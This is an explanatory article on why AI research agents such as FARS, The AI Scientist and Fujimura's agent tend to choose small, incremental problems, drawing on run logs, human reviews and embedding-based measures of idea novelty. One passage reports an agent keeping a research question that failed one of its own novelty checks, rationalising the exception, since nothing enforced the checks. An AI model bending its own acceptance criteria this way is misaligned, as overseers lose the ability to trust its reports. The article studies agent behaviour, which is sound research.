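# Why AI research agents choose small and easy problems

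## What it means for an agent to choose an easy problem

An AI research agent is a language model connected to tools (a program that runs code, a literature search, a share of a computing cluster) so that it can carry out the steps of a research project by itself. The model runs inside a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the code that calls the model in a certain order, the rules, and the limits on time and computing power. Since 2024 several groups have built agents that take a project from an idea to a finished paper, mostly in machine learning, where an experiment usually needs only a computer.

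Researchers who examine the output of AI research agents have noticed that an agent left to choose its own project tends to choose a small change to a known method, an easily available dataset, and a question that fits the existing code. The choice of problem is separate from how well the agent carries out the project, since an agent can write flawless code for an unnecessary experiment.

### From a research area to an experiment plan

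The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, visibly goes through most of the steps. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of it. In both, a person first sets the area, a subfield of machine learning. In one version the person also supplies starter code, which is a working program that trains a small model on a standard test, for example a small text-generating network on the works of Shakespeare. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the area more loosely in *FARS*. They gave their agent nine suggested topics, including continual learning (how a model can keep learning from new data without losing what it knew), and encouraged it to explore beyond them.

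Next, the agent reads existing work. FARS searches open-access papers and public code, and stores what it finds as raw text, summaries, and a survey of the field that it uses to look for gaps. Another agent, *ScientistTwo* (2026), starts more narrowly, with the best existing human method for a given problem. It lists that method's limitations and generates ideas to remove them.

Next, the agent writes candidate questions or methods and chooses among them, a stage researchers call ideation. The version of The AI Scientist that uses starter code keeps an archive of ideas that begins with the simple experiment in the code. In each round, the model adds a batch of ideas that vary or extend those already in the archive. Every entry has a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The version without starter code writes ideas in a form closer to a paper's abstract, with a problem, a new method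 and an expected outcome.

The model scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It also checks their novelty with up to ten rounds of queries to Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that are too close to existing work. In FARS, separate agents do the judging. One argues against weak directions early, and another accepts a proposal, rejects it or sends it back. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists being answerable and being important enough to justify the resources as separate conditions for a useful scientific question. An agent may judge very well whether a question is answerable but have little idea whether it is important enough.

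Philosophers of science distinguish pursuit (deciding which ideas to work on) from generating ideas and from accepting results as knowledge. According to *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026), discussion of AI in science focuses on generation and acceptance, though pursuit may be where AI has its deepest effect. Research taste is skill at pursuit, the ability to tell before the results are in which questions are worth working on.

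Last, the agent plans its experiments. The AI Scientist with starter code may plan up to five, of at most two hours each. The version without starter code limits a single run to one hour. FARS applies its limits earlier, while the agent is still looking for directions. A candidate must allow fully automated experiments, need no human labelling of data, and stay within a fixed computing budget. So these limits also restrict which questions the agent considers, and one that needs a month of training never becomes a candidate.

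### The area, the question and the outputs

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions that a person or an agent may make in a project of this kind: setting the area, formulating and selecting the specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. In most demonstrations so far, people have made the first and third decisions themselves.

In the best-known test of the AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a large machine-learning conference. They gave the system the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, and picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They still call the papers fully AI-generated, because nobody changed an idea, a line of code or a sentence in them. They point out that without this selection, the system would have produced the same papers, but among others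 and at a higher total cost.

That reasoning is sound for Lu and colleagues' claim that a machine can produce a paper from end to end. A doctoral student still does her own research when her supervisor picks the field and decides which chapters go to a journal. The reasoning is less useful for learning which problems the agent chooses. One of the three filtering criteria was whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, and simple ideas probably meet it more often than difficult ones. The three filtered papers therefore reflect both the agent's choices and the filter. FARS is better evidence of an agent's choices because Tang and colleagues released every completed paper from their public run, including the weak ones.

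### Incremental, tractable, saturated

Discussions of easy problems run three words together that mean different things.

An *incremental* idea keeps an existing question and changes or combines known methods. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) (an LLM is a large language model) writes an idea as a pair (*m*, *s*), where *m* is the motivation and *s* the proposed method. In this notation, an incremental idea keeps *m* and changes *s* using existing parts. Such work can still be hard. For example, a researcher might test whether two familiar ways of saving memory during training still work together in a model a thousand times larger. The question and both methods are old, but the answer may take weeks on thousands of processors, and the training run may collapse halfway.

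A *tractable* problem is one that the agent can expect to finish with the data, code, compute and time it has. An original question can be tractable. The first person to ask whether shuffling the answer options of a multiple-choice test changes a language model's score could have answered it in an afternoon with a public test. A problem can also be tractable for one agent and not for another. FARS has a cluster of 160 graphics processors, so it can finish many problems that an agent on a laptop cannot.

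A benchmark, a shared test on which researchers compare systems, is *saturated* when existing systems score so high that little measurable improvement is left. The term applies to tests, not ideas. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 images and the best system labels 9,970 of them correctly. A perfect system would gain only 0.3 percentage points. The standard error of a score that high is about 0.05 points, or five images, so a gain of five images could easily be luck. A brilliant new method and a trivial adjustment would score much the same, so a project to raise the score would be tractable but would teach researchers almost nothing.

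### Why an agent might take the tweak

Suppose an agent can choose between two projects. One is a tweak to a known method, which has a 0.6 probability of success and is worth 1 unit to science if it succeeds. The other is an ambitious project with a 0.05 probability of success and a value of 20 units if it succeeds.

| | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Expected reward at 1 per successful paper |
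|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweak | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ambitious project | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The ambitious project's expected value is two thirds higher than the tweak's. But suppose the agent's reward is 1 for each paper it finishes successfully, whatever the paper is worth. Then the tweak has an expected reward of 0.6 and the ambitious project 0.05, so an agent that picks the tweak has calculated correctly. The ambitious project has the higher expected reward only if its success earns more than twelve times what a successful tweak earns. Rewarding value to some degree may not be enough. If the reward is the square root of the value, success on the ambitious project earns about 4.5, for an expected reward of 0.22, still well under the tweak's 0.6.

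These numbers are invented, though models of human science have the same structure. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates a community of laboratories in which conservative ones succeed with probability 0.8 and earn 1 unit of credit per success, while risky ones succeed less often but earn between 2 and 20. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) recounts that Holmstrom and Milgrom explained in 1991 how rewards for measurable performance divert effort from contributions that are harder to measure. This result from economics bears on the example because finished papers are easy to count.

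*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers an explanation of why human researchers are rewarded for discoveries. The scientific community can see a researcher's results, but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took. A project may fail because it was ambitious or because the researcher was lazy, and rewards that protected ambitious researchers from failure would protect lazy ones too. The community therefore rewards discoveries, and scientists, who have livelihoods to protect, choose safe projects that show they have been working. Only part of this explanation applies to AI agents. An agent has no livelihood at stake, and it leaves logs of everything it ran, so a developer could in principle reward a well-executed failure, which a hiring committee can rarely do.

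Three complications change this calculation, and the simplest is that projects need different amounts of resources. If the ambitious project needs twice the computing time, it returns 0.5 per unit of computing time against the tweak's 0.6, and the tweak is then the right choice for science as well. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who already complained that testing hypotheses is "so very costly in time, energy, and money".

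Ambitious projects also depend more on luck. Twenty of them have an average total value of 20, compared with 12 for twenty tweaks, but there is a 36% chance that all twenty ambitious projects fail. With a hundred ambitious projects, that chance falls to 0.6%. Someone running a large fleet of agents can therefore take risks that would look reckless in a single run.

The third complication is the treatment of failure. Tang and colleagues accept a clear negative result as a paper, so the probability of success matters much less than whether the agent can finish the project within the budget. Under this rule, an agent still has a strong reason to avoid ideas it cannot finish, but not ideas that will probably fail.

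### When small steps become a bias

Much good science is cumulative, so a list of small projects is not evidence of a fault. *ScientistTwo* assumes that progress in AI comes from finding and overcoming the limitations of the best current work. O'Connor's examples of conservative science include a herpetologist documenting a new species of newt and a neurobiologist knocking out one gene after another in chick embryos, and she calls such work "a source of dependable incremental progress". It occasionally yields far more, as when Alexander Fleming was doing routine bacteriology and mould that got into some old dishes led him to penicillin.

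The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm, according to *Bias*, a critical review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The natural norm for a research agent is its stated goal, so its tendency to choose small, safe problems is a bias if it chooses them more often than that goal justifies. The same paper can therefore count differently for two systems. FARS is designed to produce focused contributions, and its builders say that narrow findings and negative results remain valuable, so small steps are what they asked for. The AI Scientist's prompt describes the model as an ambitious doctoral student who wants to make a significant contribution to the field, so the system falls short of its goal if most of its ideas are minor variations.

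The review objects that some systematic errors are not biases. Someone who always makes the same slip in long division is bad at division, and a referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams is incompetent but doesn't favour either. Likewise, an agent that misjudges large and small projects alike, overrating some and underrating others, has poor research taste. It is biased toward small projects only if its errors favour them, so that it passes over larger projects that would serve its goal at least as well. Showing this takes many runs and some estimate of what the goal called for, because any single small project may have been the best option available.

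There are four main possible reasons an agent might lean toward easy problems. One is training data, because the model learned to write from many existing papers, and most papers report modest advances. Another is post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust the model with human preferences or task rewards. This stage may favour plans that sound sure to work.

The third factor is the scaffold, which can rule out larger projects through its starter code, short budgets, or search procedure. In *autoresearch*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent repeatedly proposes a change to the code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the score improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that such a loop, without outside direction, tends to converge on local refinements of whatever currently works best.

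The last candidate is the choice of benchmark. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI methods rely on numerical signals, which pushes projects toward problems that can be put into numbers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ask whether agents also choose benchmarks on which they can easily score high.

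Each of these causes should produce different evidence. If training data is responsible, the preference for small steps should already exist before post-training. If post-training is responsible, the preference should appear or grow afterwards. A scaffold effect should shrink when the same model gets more time or no starter code. A benchmark effect should show up when an agent can choose between an easy test and a hard one that require the same resources. In a working system, these causes will be hard to separate, because a loop that requires a score every few minutes also requires a benchmark that can supply one.

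## What agents pick when the question is left to them

Two projects have removed most of the human selection that hides an agent's own preferences. Fujimura gave an agent on a laptop a broad research area, let it choose the question, and reported every run. The agent takes about a working day per paper. Tang and colleagues ran FARS on a large computing cluster for 417 hours and released all 166 papers it completed, an average of one every two and a half hours.

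### Thirteen development runs

Fujimura's system is a coding agent with web access and long written instructions. Fujimura developed it over 13 runs, changing the instructions between runs, and sorted each run's candidate questions by subject. Five of the runs went as follows.

| Run | Area set by the instructions | Subject of the candidates | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 of 2 on mathematics | An exact calculation for a version of the birthday problem |
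| 4 | Computer science, with problems of the "AI era" welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for AI agents | Edits that coding agents' tools silently misapply |
| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | 16 of 19 on the behaviour of AI models or on research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 9 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Ranking documents in a search system |
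| 11 | No field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 on society | Monitoring industrial chemicals in drinking water |

In the first run, the agent was given no research area and no procedure for choosing a problem. It wrote down two candidates and picked the one about the birthday problem, the classroom puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. It finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours, so lack of time cannot explain why it chose such a small problem. This was only one run, though, and the instructions at that stage did not ask the agent to look beyond its first ideas.

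From the second run to the tenth, Fujimura set the field to computer science, and the agent mostly chose questions about caches, document retrieval and software for AI agents. Small changes in the wording of the instructions went along with large changes in subject. The fairest comparison is between two runs of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When the instructions described the readers as future research agents, it wrote four candidates about AI or research practice and six about computer systems. It wrote eleven about computer systems and none about AI or research practice when the readers were described as researchers and practitioners.

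In the tenth run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching (keeping copies of data for quick reuse) or the removal of duplicate data. The run's instructions set limits of this kind, and Fujimura thinks the agent derived its topics from its own working conditions. That is plausible, but the agent may instead have a stock of familiar computer-science questions that it returns to whenever the instructions are similar. Fujimura matched seven pairs of candidates between the ninth and tenth runs, although neither run had access to the other's output. Both runs used the same model and nearly the same way of choosing, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

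Fujimura then dropped the restriction to computer science and added a sentence inviting research that uses open data to discover societal problems or help solve them. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems such as water, energy, food and health, and none matched a candidate from the previous two runs. The added sentence probably caused much of the change, but the same revision also told the agent not to take topics from the run's resource limits and named people who work on the problem as the readers. Fujimura never tried removing the restriction without adding the sentence, and describes all 13 runs as observations, not controlled comparisons, because the model and other parts of the instructions also kept changing.

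The subject changed in that run. The chosen study simulated what would happen if laboratories re-measured water samples in which they had found no PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. This is more useful to the public than another study of caches, but it is still a modest computation that needs no new measurements. The instructions also did not fully determine the subject. Given almost the same Japanese instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol used none.

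### Six checks and an outside critic

After these runs Fujimura froze the instructions and reported five consecutive runs, in all of which GPT-6.1 Sol chose the question and did the research. The agent had 12 hours to produce a draft and could run two experiments at a time, each for up to 30 minutes. One of the five runs was a pilot that the original plan had excluded. Fujimura decided to count it, and to cancel a planned later run, after seeing the results of three of the other runs. That would matter a good deal for a claim about success rates, but it matters less for the agent's choices, since Fujimura published the pilot's paper along with the others.

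The agent began by writing down the first three questions that came to mind, which it had to label as obvious. It then listed at least six technologies that had first become possible around 2024 or later. For each, it looked for a field outside computer science in which the technology would let someone make a judgement they could not make before. From this it wrote at least twelve questions and put each of them through six checks:

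1. Would the study be possible without the new technology? If so, the technology is decoration.
2. Has anyone already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem?
3. Does the main result simply follow from definitions, or from the way the data were produced?
4. Is there public ground truth (known right answers) against which to check the AI's judgements?
5. Can the agent actually use the technology, or its published outputs, on its own machine?
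6. Which decision would each possible answer change, and in which direction?

The agent had to revise or drop any question that failed one of the first four tests, and drop any that failed one of the last two. It then scored every candidate on seven scales and chose by the sum of five of them: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Feasibility did not count towards the total, but the agent had to narrow any candidate that scored very low on it.

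This scoring by itself favours ambitious questions, but the fourth and fifth checks filter for feasibility by removing any question that has no public answer key or needs a model or dataset the agent cannot get. In the last run, the second-highest-scoring candidate asked whether software that separates mixed sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it only because it could not get the software's trained model or its outputs.

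Across the five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidates. Fujimura classifies all of them as about society or the environment, in nine fields ranging from health and transport to cultural heritage, and none as about AI. The five chosen studies cover a much narrower range. One is about whether yearly satellite data can screen for changes in tree cover, and another is about how to re-sample locations in Switzerland to estimate changes in crop diversity. Two are about mapping and matching wetlands, and the fifth is about the probability that several places exceed a temperature threshold together.

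Four of the five used the same kind of satellite data. AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from 2025, turns a year of satellite observations of each patch of ground into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings are published for anyone to use. AlphaEarth Foundations and GenCast, a machine-learning weather model, appeared in the agent's list of technologies in all five runs, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, appeared in four.

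Fujimura attributes part of this convergence to the procedure. The technology must be recent, its outputs must be public, and the question must have public ground truth. Few resources meet all three conditions. The rest of the convergence may come from the model, but Fujimura did not repeat the series with another model. The evidence that the runs were independent also has a small gap. Fujimura gave each run separate settings and an instruction not to read the directories of earlier runs, but no access control enforced the instruction.

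Nothing enforced the checks either, since they were the agent's own judgements. In the second of the five runs, on temperature thresholds, the agent admitted in its selection record that someone could have studied the mathematical question before 2024. It kept the question anyway, reasoning that cheap AI weather forecasts supplied the motivation.

Before the agent made its final choice, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, critiqued its top five questions. The critic saw the questions, method outlines and closest earlier work, but not the agent's scores. It raised 119 points over the five runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them in full or in part. Some of the changes were substantial. In the Swiss crop study, the agent had planned to calibrate and validate its estimates with the same classified map, which would have hidden errors in the map. The critic's comments led it to use farmers' declarations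 instead. In the temperature study, the critic pointed out that one of the expected results was mathematically certain and therefore not a finding.

The critic did not change which candidate the agent chose in any run. This is not enough to conclude that criticism improves an agent's method but not its choice of problem, because Fujimura's rules forbade the agent to adopt or reject a candidate based on the critic's rankings or suggestions of new topics. The critic could change the choice only indirectly, by raising a point that led the agent to re-score its own list. It also came in after the agent had tested the feasibility of its top three candidates.

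Fujimura then had two other models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, review each finished paper twice. Their average scores, out of 5, were higher for correctness (4.4 and 3.8) than for novelty (3.0 and 2.2) or generality (2.6 and 2.0). The research questions got 3.2 and 3.4. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged the paper's main answer "partly" predictable from the design of the study, although the third check was meant to remove questions with built-in answers. Another reviewing model, which had access to the records during each run, had described the same problem in more detail in its reviews of the first drafts. In the tree-cover study, for example, the correction the agent tested had very little to correct, so its failure to help was largely predictable.

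Each of these scores is weak evidence on its own. The 20 reviews cover only five papers, nobody has compared the reviewers' scores with human decisions, and Fujimura told the reviewers that an AI system had written the papers. "Partly" is also the natural answer for an unsure reviewer, and a question that gets the same answer 19 times out of 20 does little to distinguish the papers. The relative scores are more informative. Both reviewers scored correctness well above novelty and generality, so they saw more weakness in the agent's choice of question than in how it worked out the answer.

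### What FARS explored

FARS had much more freedom to choose problems. Its nine starting topics included continual learning, memory in AI agents, alternatives to the standard transformer architecture, and world models (internal representations that an agent can use to predict what happens next). It cost about $186,000 to run, or $1,120 per paper.

FARS could consider only ideas within AI and machine learning that met the limits on automation, human labelling and computing. The ban on human labelling also ruled out studies that need human participants, such as testing whether people make better decisions when shown a model's explanations, however cheap the study. If the judging agent kept rejecting a proposal, the system used its best draft to avoid revising forever, so a direction could become a paper without ever producing a proposal that passed.

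Within these limits, FARS covered a wide range of topics. Tang and colleagues classified its 166 papers under 67 topics. Of these papers, 72 fall under the nine starting topics and 94 under topics that the system found for itself. The largest new topic was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers, as many as the largest starting topic. Models that combine images and text followed with 7 papers and code generation with 6. The other 68 papers on new topics are spread over 55 topics, so at least 42 topics received exactly one paper.

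*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026), an outside analysis of the first 103 papers made while FARS was still running, also found that the system kept moving between topics. It mapped the papers by similarity of content. Later papers spread into nearly empty regions of the map, although Pal and Mueller had expected the papers to cluster more and more tightly. Individual topics tended to appear in short bursts, fade, and sometimes come back. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that the map's layout depends on the software's settings, but the topic counts don't rely on the map and show the same pattern.

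The individual papers are much smaller in scope than the map suggests. Tang and colleagues chose three of the better-rated ones as representative, and each addresses a clear question about one part of a known method. The first changes the cost function that a compression method called ROCKET uses to decide how much to compress each part of a language model, and finds a modest gain in accuracy but a loss on another measure. The second tests whether correcting a model's bias towards certain positions in its input is enough to explain the gains from a technique called Attention Sorting, and finds that it is not. The third proposes a rule for choosing which layers of an existing model should keep full attention when the others switch to a mechanism that needs less computation.

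*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) matched 143 of 166 FARS papers with a human-written paper on the same topic and with the same type of contribution. Each match was cited by the FARS paper and had been accepted at a leading venue. Many human papers would pass the same test, so the result is better evidence of which areas FARS worked in than of whether it was unusually cautious there.

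### What 282 human reviews found

Tang and colleagues also had people review the papers, which is rarer and more useful than more automated scoring. They selected 88 reviewers from 583 applicants to an open call for volunteers, based on research area, academic standing and reviewing experience. Of these, 55 submitted reviews, giving 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers could inspect each paper's code, logs and raw results. They used the rating scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, and 6 is the threshold for acceptance.

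The mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. About 18% of reviews gave a 6, and none gave an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviews averaged 6. Reviewers also scored presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4. The means were 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution, and no reviewer gave a 4 for contribution. Contribution also correlated most closely with the overall rating (0.74, against 0.65 for soundness and 0.45 for presentation).

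To see why, Tang and colleagues had a language model label the strengths and weaknesses in the text of each review.

| Aspect of the paper | Reviews that praise it | Reviews that criticise it |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology and soundness | 63.5% | 63.1% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 61.0% | 92.9% |
| Motivation | 57.4% | 8.9% |
| Results | 48.9% | 58.2% |
| Writing and presentation | 38.3% | 20.2% |
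| Novelty and contribution | 31.9% | 37.6% |

Reviewers praised novelty less often than anything else, but they praised it in 54.0% of the reviews that gave a 6, compared with 21.5% of those that gave a 2 or less. Criticism of the experiments did not separate good papers from bad ones, since it appeared in every review that gave a 6. The two most common complaints, each in 46.8% of reviews, were that the paper used too few datasets or covered too narrow a domain, and that its findings might not generalise to other settings. Reviewers also criticised missing ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes) in 31.9% of reviews, weak baselines in 30.1%, and marginal gains in 21.3%.

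Most of these complaints concern how well the agent supported its claim. They aren't evidence that it chose an easy problem, because a bold project tested on one dataset would draw the same criticism. Complaints about marginal gains and lack of novelty are more relevant to problem choice, but each appears in a minority of reviews. Reviewers seldom criticized the motivation, and nearly half of them listed a well-motivated problem as a strength. The typical FARS paper seems to address a sensible question about a known method, but one whose answer changes little.

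The automated scores for the same papers were higher. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, gave FARS a mean of 5.00, while the human mean per paper was 3.23. Pal and Mueller used scores from the same automated reviewer and reached a different view of what makes a FARS paper good. In their data, low-scoring papers tended to have weak baselines and missing related work, and they concluded that rigour mattered more than novelty. Scores rose over the run, and the recent high scorers were mostly what they call "well-executed incremental contributions". They measured novelty by how rare a paper's keywords were among the other FARS papers, so a paper on an old problem could count as novel if FARS had not touched it before. An automated reviewer that rewards careful execution may therefore score a low-novelty paper higher than human experts would. The gap between human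 and automated scores is a reason to suspect that people would also score Fujimura's papers lower than the AI reviewers did, although the reviewing models were different and the size of the difference is unknown.

### Many topics, small contributions

FARS worked on 67 topics, but its contributions were small in most of them. An agent can cover many topics without making large changes to existing work. It can take one paper on reinforcement learning, one on image models and one on code generation, change one component in each, and end up with three topics and three incremental ideas. In the notation of motivation and method, *m* changes from paper to paper, but each new paper takes its *m* from existing work and makes a small change to *s*. Fujimura's candidates showed a milder form of the same pattern. They covered nine societal fields, but four of the five chosen studies used the same type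 of data. Counting topics or fields doesn't measure how far an idea moved from the papers it builds on. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examined that question using 37,802 generated ideas.

It is harder to say how much of this was the agent's choice, because Tang and colleagues had asked for focused contributions. The reviewers had instructions not to penalise short papers and to treat a rigorous refutation of a hypothesis as a full contribution, so length alone doesn't explain the low contribution scores. But the scores don't show what the same models would have proposed if asked for a few large projects.

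The reviews also have limits. The reviewers were volunteers who chose papers that interested them from a list, and 26 papers had no reviewer. For about three quarters of the reviews, the reviewer reported using a language model, mostly to polish or summarise. Most importantly, the panel read only FARS papers. Without human-written papers of the same length for comparison, we can conclude from the mean contribution score of 2.00 that reviewers were unimpressed, but not that people working under the same constraints would have done better.

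A third study, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), removes some of these doubts because it asked models for novel research. It gave six recent models the text and code of seven new papers on language processing to use as inspiration, and let them choose what to test. The models proposed 415 small experiments. Of the experiments that could be run, a panel of three AI reviewers judged that 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Of all the proposals, 44% matched a follow-up that models had listed as obvious after seeing only the paper. The experiments' small size is unsurprising because Kanke had asked for cheap ones, but a small experiment can still open a new direction. On one of the seven papers, the four larger models each made one attempt alone and one as a team, and all eight attempts put the same check first.

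In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote two thirds of the proposals that the reviewers judged both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper, and they led the other two large models on all seven papers. Every model had the same papers, tools and limits, so the difference must come from the models. GPT-6.1 Sol is also the model that chose satellite embeddings four times out of five in Fujimura's runs.

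## How far generated ideas move from the papers they start from

Tang and Yang directly measured how far agents' ideas move from existing work, which topic counts and reviews had not shown. An earlier version of their study covered 37,802 machine learning ideas, and the current version covers 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics, economics and sociology.

Tang and Yang used shared references to group papers from before 2020 into 155 research areas, because papers on related problems tend to cite the same earlier work. The areas included pancreatic cancer treatment, offshore wind power and heavy-ion physics. From these areas they drew 11,520 sets of five seed papers published between 2020 and 2025, each with one main paper and four related ones. An agent saw the titles and abstracts of a set and had to propose one novel idea.

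The study compared five frameworks for generating ideas. Zero-shot, the simplest, asks the model once. AI Scientist, of which only the ideation stage was used, has the model criticise and revise its idea over five rounds. ResearchAgent works out a problem, then a method, then an experiment, and scores each. In Agent Laboratory, a simulated postdoc and a simulated doctoral student discuss a plan, and in Co-Scientist, competing hypotheses go through a tournament. All except zero-shot could search for other papers that were available when the seed papers came out.

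Each framework ran with four open-weight models (models anyone can download) of 8 to 35 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Hermes 4, Gemma 4 and Qwen3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was too expensive for the full experiment, so it ran on only 480 seed sets from 2022. About 94% of the 232,800 runs produced a usable idea.

No agent had to carry out its idea, so running time and computing power could not limit the choice of ideas as they did in FARS. But some prompts called for modest projects. The AI Scientist's prompt excludes anything an academic lab could not afford, and Agent Laboratory's calls for a very simple experiment.

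### Turning ideas into distances

Tang and Yang put every idea and every human paper into a standard form, then used the model Qwen3-Embedding-4B to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. According to *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the text followed by an end marker, and the embedding is its internal state at that marker, a list of 2,560 numbers. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the model on pairs of texts so that related texts get similar embeddings and unrelated texts get different ones.

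Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 2,560 dimensions. Tang and Yang scaled every arrow to length 1, so only its direction matters. The cosine similarity of two arrows is then the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

*Exploration breadth* is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in the same research area. For *n* ideas with embeddings **x**₁ to **x**ₙ:

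breadth = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × the sum of (1 − **x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ) over all pairs *i* < *j*

*Exploration distance* is how far one idea lies from its seed papers. Tang and Yang add the five seed embeddings **p**₁ to **p**₅, scale the sum back to length 1 to get the seeds' centre **c**, and measure the distance from there:

**c** = (**p**₁ + … + **p**₅) / length of (**p**₁ + … + **p**₅)

distance = 1 − **x** · **c**

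Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and there were only two seeds, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the distance between them is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An idea X = (0.8, 0.6) that combines them is 0.2 from A and 0.04 from B. The breadth of the three texts is the average of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.04, or about 0.21. X's distance from the seeds is its distance from their centre, which is the sum of A and B, (1.6, 0.8), divided by its length, 1.79, or (0.894, 0.447). The similarity of X to this centre is 0.984, so its distance is 0.016.

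Tang and Yang also measured *frontier alignment* and *potential impact*. For frontier alignment, they took the most frequent 10% of keywords in a field's papers from the following year and calculated the share that appeared in the agents' ideas. For potential impact, they gave each human paper a citation score, the logarithm of one plus its citations, minus the average for other papers from the same area and year. An idea has no citations, so they estimated its impact as the average score of the 20 human papers nearest to it in the embedding space.

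| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Human papers used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | Seed papers from the same area |
| Distance from seeds | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers citing at least one seed |
| Next-year keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers citing at least one seed |
| Estimated impact | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers citing at least one seed |

The AI ideas score lower on all four measures. With this many ideas, the differences in breadth and distance are far larger than sampling error. The remaining doubts are whether each comparison is fair and how it relates to choosing easy problems.

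### Distance and the five-seed problem

The distance comparison is the least fair of the four. The agent has to base its idea on the five papers it receives, and ResearchAgent's prompt even includes an instruction to keep the main paper as the focal point. A human follow-on paper only has to cite one of the five, perhaps in passing, and its authors may never have read the other four.

In the two-number example, suppose a human paper H = (0.8, −0.6) builds on A and has nothing to do with B. H is 0.2 from A, the same distance as X. But H is 0.553 from the centre of the two seeds, while X is 0.016 from it. Most of that difference arises because X used both seeds and H used one.

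A copy of one seed paper would still score above zero, because the score measures distance from the centre, or average, of all five seeds. Two human papers from the same area are 0.599 apart on average. If the five seeds were also that far apart, each would be about 0.28 from their centre, though the real figure is probably lower because Tang and Yang chose related papers. Part of the AI ideas' average distance of 0.322 therefore comes from comparing a single text with an average of five. The zero-shot ideas, at 0.265, may be closer to the centre than the seeds are, which would be expected if the model blends all five abstracts.

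So the human figure of 0.410 is not a good estimate of how far people would move if someone gave them the same five abstracts and asked for an idea. A fairer test would use only human papers that cite several of the seeds, or measure the distance from the nearest seed. The finding that agents' ideas stay close to the average of what they have just read still holds, but we can't tell from Tang and Yang's design how much of the 0.088 gap arises because agents are more cautious than people.

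The distance also depends on the scaffold. Agent Laboratory's ideas average 0.382, only 0.027 below the human papers, and the other scaffolds that search the literature fall between 0.313 and 0.328. A large distance is not necessarily good, because an off-topic idea would also score high. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, produced ideas that were furthest from the seed papers (0.337).

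### Breadth

Breadth is a better comparison because it sets AI ideas against human papers from the same area, and Tang and Yang used equal numbers of each. They also measured breadth as the distance of each text from the centre of its area, and AI ideas were again less spread out, at 0.340 compared with 0.362 for human papers. Combining frameworks did not remove the difference. Ideas from different frameworks in the same area were 0.572 apart on average and ideas from different models 0.570, compared with 0.599 for human papers.

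The gap is only 7.5%, though, and some of it may again come from giving each agent five papers. A text that draws on five papers tends to be nearer the middle of its area than a text on a single topic. If every idea were the average of five random papers from its area, breadth would be about 0.23. The measured breadth is 0.554, so the ideas are nearly as scattered as individual papers.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* avoids the mismatch in starting points by giving the models the few earlier works that probably inspired each human paper. It classifies ideas by type rather than by distance, and finds that the models' ideas concentrate on bridging existing lines of work and synthesising methods, while human papers are spread more widely. Because two quite different methods both show that the models' ideas are narrower as a group, breadth is the most dependable of the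 four averages.

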